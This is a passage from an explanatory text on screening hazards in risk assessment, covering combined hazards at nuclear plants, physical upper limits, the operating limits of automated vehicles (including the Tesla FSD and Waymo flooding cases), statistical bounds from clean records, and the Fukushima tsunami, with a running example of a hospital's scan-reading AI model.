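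Analysts usually start with a *screening matrix*, a table with the same hazards along the top and down the side. In each cell, they mark how that pair of hazards is related and whether it needs further study. The matrix makes it hard to overlook a pair merely because it sounds odd.

Grouping makes the matrix much smaller. The 25 Japanese hazards would make 300 pairs, but their 16 groups make only 120, not counting pairs within a group. Choi and colleagues then propose four stages:

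1. **Prescreening.** Analysts use the matrix, engineering judgement and operating experience to drop pairs that clearly don't matter.
2. **Hazard screening.** They estimate how often each remaining pair would occur, on the pessimistic assumption that it always damages the core.
3. **Fragility screening.** They consider how likely the equipment is to fail, including equipment that the earlier hazard has weakened.
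4. **System screening.** They consider how the whole plant and its staff would respond.

The matrix is preliminary, and the last three stages exist only in outline, so the framework has not yet produced a final list of combinations.

*Assessing the Impact of Combined External Events* (Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues, 2022) includes risk estimates for Hungary's Paks nuclear plant. The analysts first dropped single hazards that could not occur at the site or that occurred less than once in ten million years. The remaining hazards formed 666 pairs. The analysts marked each pair as causal, correlated, independent or mutually exclusive, and for most of these relationships also noted whether the two hazards do damage in similar ways. If they do, their loads can add up on the same equipment; otherwise, one hazard may disable the protection against the other.

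Seven combinations remained for detailed assessment:

- accidents with dangerous substances in severe weather
- several accidents at nearby industrial sites with one natural cause
- an earthquake in extreme heat or cold
- a storm with high wind, extreme rain and thunder
- extreme wind and snow
- hot air and a warm Danube
- extreme cold and ice on the Danube

The analysts calculated the core damage frequency for only two of these combinations, earthquakes in hot weather (1.74 × 10⁻⁷ a year) and wind with snow (about 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year). Together they come to about a hundredth of the risk from single external hazards other than earthquakes. The remaining combinations had negligible risk or were already part of the analysis of single hazards.

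This is reassuring for Paks, but an outsider would struggle to check why a particular pair was dropped in the reduction from 666 to seven. Siklossy and colleagues judged it unreasonable to go through every pair individually and summarised their reasoning by category of hazard. The earthquake estimate also depends on rough expert judgement about the temperatures at which overheated equipment fails, and it doubles or halves if those temperatures shift by 1°C.

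A matrix of pairs also leaves out triples. The Paks analysts looked for them by studying the matrix's rows and columns and by searching for root causes that could trigger more than two hazards. This shortcut is sensible because independent triples are very rare. If three independent hazards each occur once in ten years and last a week, a given pair overlaps about once in 2,600 years, and all three overlap about once in 900,000 years. A single storm can bring wind, rain and lightning together far more often than that.

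### Why dropping hazards singly can lose a pair

Suppose the hospital moves its model to a data centre that can keep its servers cool in any heatwave on record while the grid is working. If the grid fails, a generator can run the servers and normal cooling for three days. The analysts screen out both heatwaves and grid failures because the design can handle either one alone. But cooling in a heatwave takes more power than the generator can supply, so if the grid fails during a heatwave, the servers will overheat and shut down.

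Heatwaves and grid failures are not independent, because air conditioning puts extra load on the grid in hot weather. Suppose a week-long heatwave comes every two years and the grid fails twice a year. The formula for independent hazards gives 0.5 × 2 × 168 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.019 outages during heatwaves a year, just below the illustrative limit of 0.02 used earlier for the hospital, so analysts relying on it could drop this pair as well. If one heatwave in ten brings a grid failure, the frequency is 0.05 a year, two and a half times the limit.

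The earthquake problem at Paks is similar. A moderate earthquake could disable the cooling of the plant's rooms, either by breaking equipment or by cutting its normal power supply. In moderately hot weather, safety equipment could then overheat. The earthquake and the heat could each be weaker than the plant's design basis, so an analyst who considered them separately could easily screen out both. Siklossy and colleagues recommended written procedures for powering the room cooling from the diesel generators kept for severe accidents.

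The analysts found another hidden connection in the drains. If a storm cuts outside power, the emergency diesel generators start, and their cooling water runs into the same drains as the rainwater. Two additional pipelines have reduced the load, and the analysts now consider the risk from storms negligible. To find a problem like this, analysts need to know how the plant's systems share equipment, which a list of weather hazards doesn't include.

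Taekema and Brinkman say that before combining hazards, analysts should reconsider any they dropped because the design covers them or because they rarely lead to core damage. Analysts can leave out a hazard that is itself rare enough, since a combination can't occur more often than any hazard in it. They can also leave out a hazard that puts no load on the plant.

They applied the rule to a research reactor at Petten in the Netherlands, where it returned extreme rain and extreme snow to the list and raised the number of hazards from six to eight. They examined all 64 ordered pairs, including each hazard paired with itself, and screened out every pair, partly because the analysis of single hazards had been so pessimistic that it already covered many of them.

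Hazards that analysts dropped because staff would have enough warning also deserve another look. Choi and colleagues give snowfall as an example, since staff can clear it in time, but the Paks study found large uncertainty in whether staff would clear snow from the roofs. Another hazard could also make such work harder. A chemical release from a road accident, for example, might not threaten a plant directly, but it could keep staff from moving around the site. Choi and colleagues therefore keep chemical releases for the combined analysis, even if analysts might drop them as single hazards.

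Adding combinations of correlated hazards to the total risk is an unresolved issue, according to Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026) in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*. If the hospital's two grid failures a year include the 0.05 that happen in heatwaves, adding the pair as a separate item counts those failures twice. The hospital could subtract them and use 1.95 failures a year outside heatwaves, but this correction is harder when the estimates come from different records and overlap by an unknown amount.

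### Physical upper limits

A hazard can also be too open-ended because nobody has said how severe it could become. Its surroundings sometimes limit its severity. A river can rise only so far before it overflows or breaches a dyke, and shallow water limits the height of waves. The Nuclear Energy Agency suggests using such *physical maxima* in screening, but found little or no literature on how to establish them for weather.

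Even a simple upper limit, such as maximum rainfall, depends on the period it covers. The world-record rate is more than 1,800 millimetres an hour over one minute, but only about 400 over periods close to an hour. Over several days, the total can exceed 5,000 millimetres. Designers of roof drains need the limit for a short burst, and engineers protecting a site from river flooding need the limit for a long storm.

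Analysts usually estimate rare extremes with the *generalised extreme value distribution*, a statistical model for quantities such as the highest river level in each year. It gives the probability that the year's highest level is no more than *x*:

P(highest level ≤ *x*) = exp(−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ sets the location of typical values, σ sets their spread, and ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rarer. If ξ is negative, the distribution has a ceiling at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero or positive, it has none, and a long enough wait will produce any level. (At zero, the formula takes a slightly different form.)

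The Nuclear Energy Agency illustrates the difference with hypothetical levels of 1.0 metre for a return period of 10 years, 1.5 metres for 100 years and 2.0 metres for 1,000 years. It fits the model once without an upper limit and once with starting assumptions that put the limit at 3 metres on average. A simpler calculation with the same data shows how much the results differ. The uncapped column continues the rise of half a metre for every tenfold increase in return period. The capped column follows a curve that passes through the 10-year and 1,000-year levels and has an upper limit of 3 metres.

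| Return period | Without a cap | With a 3-metre cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 10,000 years | 2.5 m | 2.3 m |
| 100,000 years | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 1 million years | 3.5 m | 2.6 m |

The curves with and without the cap are close over any period with good records, but they can lead to opposite screening decisions. Suppose a reactor's vital equipment stands at 3.2 metres. Without the cap, water reaches it about once in 250,000 years (4 × 10⁻⁶ a year). If that flood always damaged the core, the frequency of core damage from it would be four times the main American threshold. With the cap, water never reaches the equipment, so the analysts drop the flood. Since both curves fit the data almost equally well, the case for dropping the flood depends almost entirely on the evidence for the cap. A dyke of known height may be good evidence, but a century of records without a higher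 flood is not.

For many hazards, analysts can't establish a useful physical maximum. The ASAMPSA_E project cites earthquakes in seismically active regions and, for coastal sites, tsunamis caused by asteroids. It proposes choosing a severity by its *exceedance frequency*, which is how often an event at least that severe occurs. For nuclear risk assessment, it suggests a cutoff of around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ a year, or lower.

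This gives analysts a stopping point and is more honest than inventing a maximum, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about the most extreme events. At 10⁻⁷ a year, the uncapped curve gives a flood of 4 metres and the capped one about 2.75 metres. Analysts still have to justify the curve, and because worse events remain possible, they should describe the chosen severity as a decision about which risks to leave out.

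The hospital's scans can't be darker than completely black, but this physical limit is useless because everyone would notice a black scan. The hospital could instead set its own limit by refusing to use the model on images outside a tested range of brightness.

### Events that would overwhelm everything else

Fiely and colleagues argue that analysts can exclude the largest meteorites because the plant's failure would add little to the harm from the impact, and they apply the same reasoning to volcanic super-eruptions. They cite an estimate that Yellowstone produces one about every 730,000 years, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is too frequent to exclude under the strict limits for new reactors. They argue that analysts should still be able to exclude it because the eruption would destroy the entire area within 60 miles of the volcano.

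They don't extend the argument to plants between 60 and 500 miles away, where the eruption could still plausibly lead to core damage. That outer zone makes up more than 98% of the area within 500 miles. As with the smaller meteorites, a reactor accident could harm many survivors, and ash on the roads would make it harder for them to leave. The eruption therefore has to stay in the analysis for most of the affected area.

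Fiely and colleagues also appeal to the NRC's safety goals, one of which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people nearby face from other accidents. They suggest that studying such rare events in detail may go beyond what the goals require. This supports ignoring a hazard that adds very little risk. But the goals compare a reactor's risk with that of everyday accidents, and they are not a reason to count deaths from a reactor accident for less because they follow a disaster.

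A fairer test compares two versions of the same disaster, one in which the system fails and one in which it keeps working. If a meteorite kills nearly everyone either way, the difference is small and analysts can reasonably leave the event out. The difference can be large if many people survive, if the failure causes harm that lasts for years, or if survivors need the system in order to recover.

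The last of these matters most for the hospital. An earthquake that injured thousands of people in the city would do far more harm than losing the hospital's AI model on an ordinary day. But it would also send hundreds of patients for urgent scans, leaving radiologists little time to read scans the model hadn't marked. The hospital should therefore keep earthquakes on its list, and pandemics for the same reason.

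## Excluding hazards by limiting where a system may operate

Analysts use the screening criteria described so far to judge whether a hazard matters for a given use of the system, but operators can also change that use. If fog makes an automated car dangerous, its operator can prohibit driving it in fog, and analysts can then argue that fog needs no detailed study. The hospital's limit on image brightness works the same way.

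An automated system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include places, times of day, weather and types of road. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city when visibility is above 200 metres. US rules similarly limit small drones, generally requiring three miles of visibility and a height of no more than 400 feet. A warehouse robot might work only on dry, level floors in areas closed to the public.

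### The argument for dropping fog

The exclusion rests on three premises:

1. The limit is precise enough to show which side of it the system is on.
2. The system or its operator detects that the system is crossing the limit, or is about to.
3. A safe response is still possible in the time that remains.

A ban doesn't make fog any rarer, so analysts who rely on one still have a risk to estimate:

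frequency of the loss = encounters with fog × probability that detection or response fails × probability of the loss, given that failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet is banned from driving in fog but still runs into it 200 times a year. If detection or response fails in one encounter out of 50, and one in 100 of those failures ends in a crash, the fleet would have 0.04 fog crashes a year. Analysts can exclude fog as a hazard only if they have evidence that this rate is low enough.

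### Sudden fog

The rule "no driving in fog" is too vague to apply. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility falls below a kilometre, while many drivers would use the word only for much thicker conditions. Requiring at least 200 metres of visibility is better, but the operator also has to specify how the car measures it. A weather station ten kilometres away may report clear air while fog fills a valley on the route. The car's own cameras can estimate visibility, but a dark, empty road may have nothing 200 metres ahead for them to detect.

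The time to respond can be very short. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 92 metres to stop. In a fog bank with 50 metres of visibility, it would hit a stationary lorry. To stop in time, it would have to slow to less than about 70 km/h before entering the fog.

Stopping in the fog is also dangerous, because the next vehicle may not see the car. It is usually safer to continue slowly to an exit, but the car is then driving in the condition that the analysts excluded. Developers therefore have to test some driving in fog even if the operator forbids it. Drones have a similar problem because they must fly back or land in whatever visibility is left, while warehouse robots can usually just stop.

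### Low sun and the Tesla investigation

The sun's position is easy to calculate for any road and time, but glare also depends on clouds, wet tarmac and dirt on the glass. An operator could set a precise limit by banning driving towards the sun when it is less than ten degrees above the horizon, but a car would then have to stop operating whenever its route turned west on a clear evening. Detecting glare is difficult because it blinds the camera that has to recognise it. Glare can also begin within a second, as the car turns a corner.

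The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated crashes of this kind involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA classes FSD as driver assistance, so a human driver has to supervise it. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road. Separate software is meant to detect when their view is degraded and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, by which time it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility in the crashes reviewed, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD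 lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

The agency's later questions to Tesla cover all three premises. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, how soon an alert follows, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD handing over control. The letter quotes a Tesla post that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". If that is accurate, drivers have no stated limit to watch for. NHTSA says the drivers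 in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

The letter also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The change might annoy drivers less, but a driver who misses the alert has less time to act. Similarly, if engineers make the detection software less sensitive, the car brakes for fewer harmless shadows but misses more real glare.

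The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA planned to include six more recent incidents in it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, described the investigation as still under way. NHTSA's findings are therefore preliminary, but they show that a supervising driver does not make up for poor detection if the driver learns of the problem just before impact.

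### A flooded road and the Waymo recall

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so the car and the company must detect and respond to every hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept it into a creek, and WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that crews recovered it four days later. The car had detected the water in time to slow down, so the failure was in its choice of response.

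The same day, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times where faster roads were more likely to flood. It then recalled the software in all 3,791 affected vehicles.

A month later, on 20 May, the new limit failed in Atlanta when a sudden downpour trapped an empty Waymo car in standing water. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's internal triggers took effect. This time, the operator did not detect soon enough that the car was leaving its permitted conditions.

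The car could not fully make up for a late warning. In *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou told WSB-TV that such cars typically struggle to estimate a puddle's depth precisely. This also makes it hard to set a useful limit, because a car that can't measure depth can't follow a rule against entering water deeper than 15 centimetres, while a rule against entering any standing water is easier to follow but would stop the car at every puddle.

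Waymo then paused service in Atlanta and five other southern cities. NHTSA had noted in its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and had required an amended report describing it. Six months later, on 18 November, Waymo suspended rides in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and blocked traffic, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later, the company announced another pause in the region, this time ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

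Pausing service based on a forecast gives the company far more time to respond than relying on a sensor on the car, because the cars can be in their depots before the rain starts. However, the company loses rides on roads that would have stayed dry, and the pause doesn't help with a storm that nobody forecast. Stopping the cars after they have set out can create another hazard. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo cars halted in the middle of San Francisco's streets during a power cut in 2025.

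The hospital's limit on brightness is easier to defend. A program can measure an image's brightness before the model reads it, and if the image is outside the permitted range, the hospital can safely send the scan to a radiologist without the model's marks. But this is only safe if there are enough radiologists. If a scanner update puts every image outside the range, the limit will still prevent wrong diagnoses by the model, but patients will be diagnosed late because radiologists can't keep up.

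### Triggering conditions and ISO 21448

In each of these cases, the car could fail without anything having broken. ISO 21448, an international standard of 2022, deals with such failures in road vehicles. A *triggering condition* in the standard is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. It does so through a weakness in the system, which may be in its specification or its performance. Low sun triggers a crash only if the cameras cannot cope with it, and the same sun would not affect a radar. (An attacker could also blind a camera on purpose, but that is a matter for security analysis.)

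The standard divides all driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples are invented, and those in the bottom row are meant to be scenarios that nobody has thought of yet.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun blinds the cameras | Light rain, in which the car has passed its tests |
| Unknown | A flooded lane reflects the sky and looks like dry road | An odd pattern of shadows has no effect on the car |

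Developers start with the known hazardous scenarios. For each one, they can improve the sensors or software, or restrict the operational design domain so that the car no longer encounters the scenario. They then test whether the change worked. If it did, the scenario either becomes known and not hazardous or falls outside the domain.

Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to address because developers have to find them first. They can use systematic methods such as STPA, long drives on public roads, simulations that combine conditions at random, and reports from cars already in service. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known hazardous area, where developers can work on it. The standard allows for some unknown hazards to remain, but developers must provide evidence that the remaining risk meets a stated criterion, and must continue monitoring after release.

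A scenario can remain unsafe after it has been identified. WPXI notes that another empty Waymo car had needed rescue from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, sixteen days before the one that washed away. Flooded roads were therefore a known hazard by then, but the second car still had no adequate response.

Restricting the operating domain also adds scenarios to test. Once an operator bans driving in fog, developers need to test what happens when a car enters a fog bank at speed, when the visibility sensor is dirty, and when visibility hovers around the limit so that the car repeatedly stops and restarts.

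ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the AI components of a vehicle, such as a neural network that recognises other cars in camera images. Engineers cannot tell from such a network's code when it will fail, and its weaknesses often come from its training data. Under this guidance, developers therefore turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component and its data. They check the data for gaps and wrong labels, test the component, and monitor it in use. They use the results in a structured argument that the component is safe enough.

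If a car's domain includes low sun on wet roads, for example, the training data need enough correctly labelled images of those conditions, and developers need separate images for testing. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for this kind of evidence, including how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust its datasets contain and how often the detection software was wrong. This approach makes gaps easier to find for listed conditions, but it helps less with conditions missing from both the list and the data.

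### What a clean record can prove

Developers often point to a long record without accidents as evidence that few unknown hazards remain. The strength of that evidence is easy to calculate. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

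The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 trips without a crash, developers can say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 3 per 1,000 trips. The hospital's figure of 300,000 error-free scans came from the same rule.

Multiplying the bound by *n* always gives three events. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week, and a week without a flood incident would still be consistent with a long-run average of up to three incidents a week.

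For a rare trigger, the number that counts is how often the car has met the trigger. Suppose a certain kind of glare occurs once in every 10 million miles. A test of 100 million miles would include about ten encounters. If the car handled all ten safely, its failure rate in that glare could still be as high as 26%. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 30%, because it is less accurate when *n* is small.)

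This weakens a claim in another Tesla post that NHTSA's letter quotes. In that post, Tesla says that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and infers that FSD "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At that rate, the fleet would drive about 200 million miles and meet the glare about 20 times each day. The fleet is an excellent source of examples, but an encounter tests FSD only if FSD is driving, and it adds to the evidence only if Tesla can find it in its data and see how it ended.

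The bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose a robotaxi company completes 10,000 trips without a serious incident in a dry city where 1% of trips are in rain. The overall bound is 3 in 10,000. For rain alone, the company has 100 trips and a bound of 3 in 100. If it moves to a city where 20% of trips are in rain, incidents in rain could occur on as many as 60 in 10,000 trips (0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006), 20 times the original bound.

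Trials that share their conditions add less evidence than the same number of independent trials. A thousand camera images from one drive through fog are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because they share one fog, road and car.

When an operator widens the domain, *n* restarts at zero for the added conditions, however many miles the system has driven elsewhere. Waymo's record on freeways suggests that it can be hard to tell when a restriction is no longer needed. The company paused freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and later resumed it. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported on 20 November that the company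 was still working on a remedy.

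## Hazards with little or no record

Analysts can estimate how often the grid fails or a cable breaks because both have happened many times. They lack such a record for a *poorly characterised hazard*, one whose frequency, severity or mechanism they know too little about to make a reliable estimate. The screening tools that still work depend on which of these three is poorly known.

### Four kinds of ignorance

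| What is missing | Example at the hospital | Tools that still work | Tools that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to count | An earthquake strong enough to wreck the data centre | Distance, impact and bounding analysis | A precise frequency |
| A steady rate | Heatwaves in a warming climate | Impact, and warning time if staff follow the trend | A frequency averaged over a long record |
| The mechanism | The model sometimes misses large bleeds, and nobody knows why | Counting the errors and assuming the worst consequence | Distance, severity and inclusion |
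| The hazard itself | None, because nobody has thought of it | None | All |

Analysts may not need a frequency for a hazard they understand well. Lin (2014), in *Insights from the Analyses of Other External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, gives the example of mussels, clams and algae that grow in a plant's cooling water. Their growth doesn't suit a frequency calculation, so analysts consider whether the plant's chemical treatment controls it. They can generally screen out the hazard under the warning-time criterion.

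When the rate is changing, analysts have to choose between more data and more relevant data. Suppose the data centre's region has had six severe heatwaves in 40 years, four of them in the last ten. The whole record gives 0.15 a year and the last decade gives 0.4. The second figure is more relevant, but with only four events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1 a year. (Attackers who adapt to defences also change the rate, but on purpose.)

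If the hospital can't explain why the model misses large bleeds, it can still count the misses. But it can't tell whether the next scanner update will make them more common, or whether another hazard on the list already covers them.

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), an NRC report by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), uses a similar division. *Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers in a risk model, such as failure rates. *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns what the model leaves out, whether or not the analysts know they have left it out. Bounding analysis can deal only with known omissions. For unknown omissions, plants depend on monitoring and on safety margins, which are extra strength beyond what the calculations require.

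### A solar storm stronger than any on record

Solar storms can drive electric currents through power lines, which may destabilise the grid and damage its transformers. Fiely and colleagues, whose meteorite calculation appeared earlier, also tried to screen out solar storms for new reactors. They ignored weak storms because their effects are negligible. They assumed that any storm stronger than the one of March 1989 cuts off the plant's outside power beyond recovery, and that a storm stronger than any on record also damages the plant's instruments and controls.

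Nobody has observed a storm of that last kind in 400 years. An estimate of zero would treat it as impossible, so Fiely and colleagues add half an event to the count:

frequency = (events observed + 0.5) ÷ years of observation = 0.5 ÷ 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year

They then multiply each frequency by the conditional probability of core damage, which they put at about 10⁻⁶ or less.

| Storm | Times a year | Conditional probability | Core damage a year |
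|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than March 1989 | 1.961 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 1.96 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stronger than any on record | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is about twice the strict limit of 10⁻⁸ a year that the 1% rule gives for a new reactor, so the analysts can't screen out solar storms with this calculation. The storm that nobody has seen contributes only 6% of the total. A better estimate of its frequency would not change the decision, because the moderate storms exceed the limit on their own.

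A better estimate of the conditional probability of core damage might bring the total low enough to pass, which would require a value below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for both kinds of storm. But Fiely and colleagues use the same 10⁻⁶ whether or not the plant loses its controls. If losing them made core damage ten times more likely, the strongest storms alone would contribute 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Engineers can study how a plant behaves without outside power or controls, whereas waiting for more storms would take centuries.

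### What the extra half-event assumes

The 0.5 comes from a *prior*, a statement of what the analyst believes about the frequency before looking at the record. The formula matches the Jeffreys prior, which gives each possible frequency λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. (Fiely and colleagues call theirs a constrained prior, but that would need an initial guess at the mean, and their formula has none.) The probability of seeing no event in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*), so after a clean record the weights become:

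weight of λ ∝ λ^(−1/2) × e^(−λ*T*)

This distribution has a mean of 0.5/*T*. For *T* = 400 years, its median is 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and the middle 90% runs from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³, almost a thousandfold range. A prior that gave every frequency equal weight would double the mean to 2.5 × 10⁻³.

The calculation assumes that the frequency is constant and that the record would have shown any such event. Nobody measured solar flares 400 years ago, so Fiely and colleagues rely on an argument about sunspots by Schrijver and colleagues (2012). An extreme flare, with an energy of about 10³⁴ ergs, would need spots covering just over 10% of a solar hemisphere. People could see spots that large without a telescope, but four centuries of scientific observation have recorded none. Schrijver and colleagues add that people have watched sunrises and sunsets for millennia without reporting any. Counting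 2,000 years instead of 400 would cut the estimate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, although the lack of reports in ancient chronicles is weaker evidence.

The prior also includes no physical information about the hazard. The formula gives 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year for any event absent from a 400-year record, even one that is physically impossible. If a hazard were certain to damage the core, analysts would need a record of more than 50 million years without the event to get the estimated core damage frequency below 10⁻⁸ a year. Fiely and colleagues therefore expect that a better estimate would require studying the phenomenon itself.

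### Mean and median

The mean of the estimate for the strongest storms is more than twice its median, and a gap like this can decide whether a hazard stays on the list. Analysts often describe an uncertain frequency with a *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. They specify its median and its *error factor*, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. The mean is then:

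mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

If the median is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the error factor is 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The mean is then above a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year even though the median is below it.

| Error factor | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
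| 30 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The median is the same in every row. The mean rises because the analysts are less sure of the frequency, and it crosses the limit at an error factor of about 7.

Despite this, the Nuclear Energy Agency found that screening guidance almost never considers uncertainty. The agency recommends using the same statistic for every hazard. Drouin and colleagues note that many of the NRC's guidelines for risk results call for the mean. The mean is the better choice because the means for separate hazards add up to the expected total. If analysts screened out 100 hazards, each with the distribution in the middle row, they should expect a total of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ losses a year. Adding the medians would give only 5 × 10⁻⁵.

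The mean depends heavily on the upper end of the distribution, where analysts have the least evidence. An analyst who states an error factor of 3 when 10 is justified can lower the mean enough to get a hazard dropped without having learned anything new about it.

### The stages of NUREG-1855

Drouin and colleagues set out what analysts can do about a hazard that their risk model leaves out. The order runs from the least work to the most, and the last three stages are all forms of quantitative screening:

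1. **Qualitative screening.** The analysts apply criteria such as distance and inclusion. Drouin and colleagues don't accept compliance with the plant's design basis as a reason, because a calculation might show that the hazard still adds too much risk.
2. **Bounding analysis.** The analysts combine the worst credible outcome with an upper limit on its frequency.
3. **Conservative analysis.** They relax some of the worst-case assumptions, for example by using a high probability of operator error instead of assuming that operators always fail.
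4. **Limited realistic analysis.** They model the hazard in more detail, but only until they can show that it is small. If the initiating event is too frequent to drop, they look at the individual accident sequences that follow from it.

A bounding analysis has to cover the hazard's whole range. For example, Drouin and colleagues explain that an analysis of pipe breaks 8 to 24 inches wide is not bounding, because a smaller or larger break could be worse.

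The hospital would make the same mistake with solar storms if its analysts counted only storms stronger than any on record. Suppose they take the 95th percentile of the rate of such storms, 0.0048 a year, and assume that each one causes an outage at the data centre. The result is well below the hospital's illustrative limit of 0.02 outages a year. But a true bound must include moderate storms, which bring the total to about 0.024, so the hazard fails at the second stage.

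In the third stage, the analysts could consider how the grid performed in 1989, when the storm did not cut outside power at any nuclear plant. If they could justify assuming that at most one moderate storm in four would cause an outage, the total would fall to just under 0.01, and the hazard would pass. They should also check whether the number of outages is the right measure, because a storm that destroyed transformers might stop the model for a month, and that would count as a single outage under the hospital's limit.

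If a hazard remains after all four stages and could affect the decision, a plant operator can either build a full model of it or change the plan so that the hazard no longer affects it, much as a robotaxi company restricts where its cars drive. If no NRC-endorsed standard covers the hazard, the operator can submit the pessimistic estimate instead.

Drouin and colleagues call an outcome "credible" if relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis. If those experts share a mistaken theory about a poorly characterised hazard, the worst credible outcome may be far milder than what could actually happen.

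### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

Before 2011, seismologists generally didn't expect a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench, off Japan's north-east coast. According to the Investigation Committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of a Japanese government inquiry, many thought that earthquakes of that size occurred only where the plates were young, as off Chile and Alaska. Another common view was that what had not happened before would not happen in future. Seismologists expected at most about magnitude 7.5 close to the Fukushima coast, based on four centuries of records.

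In July 2002, a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, warned instead that a *tsunami earthquake*, which produces a larger wave than its shaking would suggest, could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the trench, including the sea off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki agreed, arguing that the record was too short to rule one out. After 2011 he withdrew his theory of how such earthquakes work, but his argument about the record did not depend on that theory.

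Older evidence also suggested a danger. A tsunami from the Jogan earthquake of 869 had left sand deposits inland. From about 2008, researchers were developing a model of the tsunami's source, although the size of the wave at Fukushima remained uncertain.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, made a trial calculation of tsunami heights in April and May 2008, based on the 2002 warning. *tepco knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), an article reposted on a blog, gives the results as 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the water intake and up to 15.7 metres above sea level around four of the reactors. A later calculation for an earthquake like Jogan gave 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the intake.

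By then, the government's Central Disaster Management Council had left such earthquakes out of its planning. Its staff had proposed planning only for parts of the trench with large earthquakes on record. Many members of its expert panel objected, but the final report of 2006 covered only earthquakes that had occurred. The staff later told the Investigation Committee that they needed persuasive grounds to include an earthquake, because including it created a legal duty to draw up plans. The 2002 warning gave a probability but no fault model for calculating the tsunami.

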